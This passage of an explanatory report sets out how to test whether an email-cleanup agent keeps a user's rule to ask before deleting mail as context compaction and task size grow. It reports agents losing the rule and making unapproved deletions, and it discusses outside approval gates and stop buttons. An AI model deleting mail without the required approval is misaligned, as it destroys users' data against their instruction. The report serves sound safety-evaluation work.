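The runs with 300 and 340 emails involve nearly the same amount of reading, so a large difference between them would suggest that compaction is the cause. A cleaner comparison uses 340 emails in every run and raises the compaction threshold to 190,000 tokens in half of them, so their context reaches 175,000 tokens without compaction. Those runs serve as the control group that Wang and colleagues' inbox test lacked.

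The evaluator also has to check that each run reached the threshold it was meant to test. In early versions of the inbox test, the agent sometimes decided it had finished before it had read all the mail. Wang and colleagues had the scripted user tell the agent how many messages remained, and they replaced any session that ended before compaction. Models also fill their contexts at different speeds. In Salle and colleagues' experiments with the compaction threshold at 160,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted only about once per run, far less often than GPT-5.3-Codex. This was partly because Gemini took fewer steps and its tools returned much shorter outputs.

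The rule should be worded the way users would type it. In histories of tool-using agents, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 24% of plainly worded rules and 38% of rules introduced with "This is an important constraint". An evaluator who writes more emphatic instructions than users do will overestimate how many rules are kept.

### Changing one quantity at a time

Adding emails increases both the amount of text and the number of decisions. The evaluator can increase the text alone by keeping 50 emails and lengthening each to 6,400 tokens. The agent still makes 50 decisions, but it reads 320,000 tokens and the scaffold compacts the context twice.

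The evaluator can increase the horizon alone by keeping the inbox at 50 short emails and adding required steps, such as checking whether the company has paid a supplier before proposing to delete the supplier's message. Wang, Bai and colleagues made each larger set of tasks by adding longer tasks to the previous set. This keeps the kind of work the same, but an average over the whole set can hide a drop in performance on the longer tasks. If the agent completes 90% of the old tasks and 30% of an equal number of new ones, the average is 60%, so the evaluator should report results for the new tasks separately.

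Spending caps are the cheapest quantity to vary, because runs under one cap also give the success rate at every lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, does this by setting a single cap and tracking each run's spending. However, its agents did not know their caps, so the evaluator also has to run the agent under the real cap and tell it as much about the cap as it would know in use.

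Testing two levels of each of the three quantities in every combination takes eight sets of runs. The combinations are worth testing because some failures occur only when two causes are present together. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, most of GPT-5.5's violations required both a long history and rules that were not repeated.

### What to record

The email agent succeeds if it suggests the right emails. To measure whether it follows the rule, the evaluator needs a log of every call to the delete tool and every approval, so that a program can compare them. It also helps to record whether each summary still contains the rule and how often the agent had a reason to break it.

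A language model can check the summaries, but a person should check a sample of its verdicts. In Salle and colleagues' study, one researcher labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed well. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the model marked a rule as kept and the researcher marked it as lost, so the model probably undercounted the losses.

Runs that crash or produce nothing also belong in the results. Salle and colleagues calculated their main scores only from runs that produced a valid submission and reported the failures separately. That suits a study of compaction, but the company's customers will experience the failures too.

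### How many runs are enough?

If the agent breaks the rule in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible after n clean runs, which is about 3/n for large n, the same rule of thumb as for counting steps.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
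|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A violation that occurs in 1% of runs has an 18% chance of appearing in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 300. An evaluator needs about 470 runs to show that the rate is below 1% while allowing for one violation.

Even a 1% bound may not be good enough. If 10,000 people each use the agent once a month, violations could still occur in up to 100 mailboxes every month.

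These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the evaluator runs the agent 30 times on each of ten mailboxes. If violations depend on something in the mailbox, such as a newsletter that tells readers to delete old issues, the evaluator has tested ten cases and not 300. The bound is then 26%. Running the agent once on each of 300 different mailboxes would be better.

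Comparing two sizes also takes many runs. If the true violation rate is 5% in small mailboxes and 15% in large ones, the evaluator needs about 140 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This can save money, but stability is a poor reason to stop looking for rare violations. After 20 runs without a violation, the estimated rate is stable at zero, but the true rate could still be 14%. The evaluator should choose the required upper bound on the violation rate before testing starts.

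### The cost of full-size runs

Long runs are expensive partly because the model reprocesses its whole context at every step. Suppose the email agent reads ten emails per step. With 50 emails, it processes about 100,000 tokens. With 5,000 emails, it processes about 45 million, so 100 times as much mail requires 450 times as many tokens. If the average price is $1 per million tokens, a small run costs 10 cents and a full-size run $45. Three hundred full-size runs would cost $13,500.

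Most published agent tests are much cheaper per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. The article also reports that costs differed 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks, so an evaluator should price a few runs with the real scaffold before planning the rest.

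The cheapest useful test is to replay a single compaction. The evaluator assembles a 160,000-token history from recorded sessions, places the rule where a user would have written it, and asks the model for a summary. Each summary costs about 16 cents at the assumed price, so 300 cost about $48. Wang and colleagues used this method, and 750 compactions of 100,000 tokens took them about five hours with an open model on one graphics processor.

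A replay keeps the history, the summary and the distance between the rule and the summary request at their real lengths. Some histories should start with an earlier summary instead of the user's message, because later compactions start from one. The evaluator can let the agent continue from each summary for a few steps and see whether the agent deletes anything. A replay cannot show what happens over 16 compactions in a row.

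### A scale-down test

To study repeated compaction cheaply, the evaluator can shrink the whole job to a tenth of its size, with 500 emails and 16 compactions. The compaction threshold should be 20,500 tokens, which leaves room for 31 emails between compactions. Dividing the original threshold by ten would give 16,000 tokens, but the system prompt and other fixed text still take up 5,000 of those, so only 22 emails would fit and the scaffold would compact 22 times. The agent should also read one email per step instead of ten, so that it still takes 500 steps. This run would process about 7 million tokens and cost $7.

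An evaluation that shortens the history must also shorten the summary in proportion. Suppose the model writes 600 tokens to summarise 155,000 tokens of mail, or one token for about every 260. If the evaluator cuts only the history, to a tenth of its length, the summary will stay almost as long, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests. The small test would then have almost ten times as much summary for each email, so the rule would be more likely to survive than in real use. Limiting the summary to 60 tokens restores the compression ratio.

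A limit of 60 tokens is only a starting point, because the rule is still the same length and is now much closer to the summary request. The evaluator can try limits of 60, 150 and 300 tokens and keep the one at which summaries drop the rule about as often as they do in the full-length replays. Engineers do something similar when they slow a laboratory stirrer until it mixes as badly as the one in the factory.

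A few full-size runs can then check the scale-down test. These runs should not have been used to choose the summary limit, and the evaluator should decide beforehand how closely their results must match the test's. Twenty runs would cost about $900. Suppose the rule is still present before 224 of the compactions in those runs, and is lost in 11 of them. The loss rate is then about 5% per compaction, but it could plausibly be between 2.8% and 8.6%. If the rate is the same at every compaction, the rule would survive all 16 compactions in between 24% and 63% of runs.

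If the rule survives in 90% of the scale-down runs, the test is clearly too easy. If it survives in 45%, the test has passed, but the evidence is too weak to show that it is accurate to within a few percentage points. The evaluator also has to compare the number of unapproved deletions, because the agent can lose the rule equally often in two tests and still act differently afterwards.

### Fitted curves or full-size runs?

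An evaluator could also fit a curve to results from smaller mailboxes and extend it to larger ones, but the data have to come from both sides of the threshold. If the agent never breaks the rule with 50 to 300 emails, the curve is a flat line that predicts no violations with 5,000. A curve based on runs with 340 and 1,600 emails is more likely to be accurate, though the evaluator still has to test its prediction for 5,000.

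Results on small tasks can distort a fitted curve's estimates for large ones. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper. Other reasonable choices of curve changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. A company that mainly cares about mailboxes of 5,000 emails should therefore spend much of its evaluation budget on runs of that size.

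Sometimes the company can avoid the large task by splitting it. Most decisions about old emails are independent, so the scaffold could divide 5,000 emails into 17 batches of at most 300 and start each with an empty context and the user's original instruction. No batch would trigger a compaction, and 300 runs at that size without a violation would give an upper bound of 1% on the chance of a violation per batch. At 1% per batch, the chance of at least one violation in a mailbox is still about 16%.

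The company can then state its tested range. It might report that it tested a particular model and scaffold on mailboxes of 50 to 5,000 emails, averaging 500 tokens each, with up to 16 compactions. If it saw no unapproved deletions in 300 runs with one compaction and 20 runs with 16, the upper bounds on the rate of runs with such deletions are 1% and 14%. A mailbox of 20,000 emails is outside the tested range, so the scaffold should refuse or divide it.

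### Releasing the agent in stages

Test mailboxes will not contain everything that real ones do, so the company could begin with a version of the delete tool that records each call and hides the email from the agent without deleting it. Users would see only the suggested deletions. The company would get full-size results from real mailboxes without risking any mail.

When releasing the agent, the company might borrow the tenfold boundary from drug manufacturing. The agent could work on mailboxes up to ten times as large as those it had already handled well, and the company would review the results before each increase. If the agent had started with mailboxes of 50 emails, the limits would be 500, then 5,000, then 50,000.

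This rule would not have prevented the compaction problem, because the first step takes the agent past 310 emails. It would have limited the damage, since the first mailboxes affected would have held at most 500 emails. There is no theoretical reason to choose ten. A better rule would also forbid any step that crosses a threshold the company has not tested. Each stage also needs to be long enough to cover about 300 mailboxes without a violation, which would show that the violation rate is below 1%.

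Even a careful tenfold rule would miss several kinds of change:

- *Growth in something the company does not count.* If the agent starts reading attachments and the average email grows from 500 tokens to 5,000, a mailbox of 500 emails triggers 16 compactions instead of one.
- *More users.* A violation that affects one mailbox in 10,000 will probably not appear among 100 users. Among 100,000 users, it will affect about ten, even if no mailbox has grown. Ritonavir's second crystal form appeared after many batches of the usual size.
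- *A new component.* Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for other models. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, this made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18.

Because of these gaps, the company should enforce approval outside the model by making the delete tool require a user's click. A stop button can cut off the agent's access to the mailbox instead of sending the agent another message. The company can also keep deleted mail for 30 days and limit deletions per session.

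If an agent loses the rule, such a gate blocks its attempt and prevents harm. The company should count these blocked attempts. If they become more common in larger mailboxes, the agent's behaviour has changed, even though nobody has lost an email. The temperatures of Morton's earlier batches were the same kind of warning.

The approval step can also fail as the task grows. If the agent suggests 3,000 deletions and the user spends five seconds on each, approving them takes more than four hours. Many users would start clicking without reading. Approving all deletions from one sender at once is faster, but each mistaken click then deletes more mail. The company therefore also has to test the approval step with real users and full-size mailboxes.

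### What evaluators and official guidance ask for

Official guidance in 2026 covers repeated runs and realistic conditions but gives little advice on task size. NAAIMES is an international network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to make their tests resemble real use, including in task complexity, and to calculate how many test items they need. It also recommends small runs before a full one, but their purpose is to find faults in the evaluation.

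NAAIMES does not cover tests of agents on long tasks, though it says many of its practices apply to them. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A scale-down test is one such version. Drug regulators settled the equivalent question by accepting small-scale models that a company has shown to represent the full process.

The American standards agency NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance for automated benchmarks until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they used five per task in their own study of 14 models. Repeated runs show whether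 an agent always fails on the same tasks, which a developer may be able to fix, or fails unpredictably.

They also ask evaluators to report broken rules and the severity of the harm separately from accuracy. To test robustness, they recommend rewording instructions, changing data formats and simulating technical faults. They don't list task size, but an evaluator could add it to the same design.

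Some evaluators vary size, mostly to measure what models can do. METR varies the length of tasks, and AISI varies token budgets. AISI found that performance on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, was still improving at ten times the budget public evaluations typically report. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that many evaluations still use a single restrictive budget, and argues for reporting results across a range of budgets.

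Salle and colleagues also cite AI laboratories' comparisons of ways to handle long contexts. Anthropic found that clearing old tool results improved its score on an internal search test by 29%, and DeepSeek and the Kimi team compared ways to continue work beyond the context window. As Salle and colleagues describe them, these results cover performance but not whether the agents kept their users' rules.

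Academic researchers, such as Wang and colleagues and Salle and colleagues, have run most of the experiments that vary size to study whether agents follow rules. Larger evaluators could add such a test with little extra work. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens already go through many compactions, so AISI could give the agent a harmless rule at the start, such as asking before it overwrites a file, and count how often the agent breaks it.
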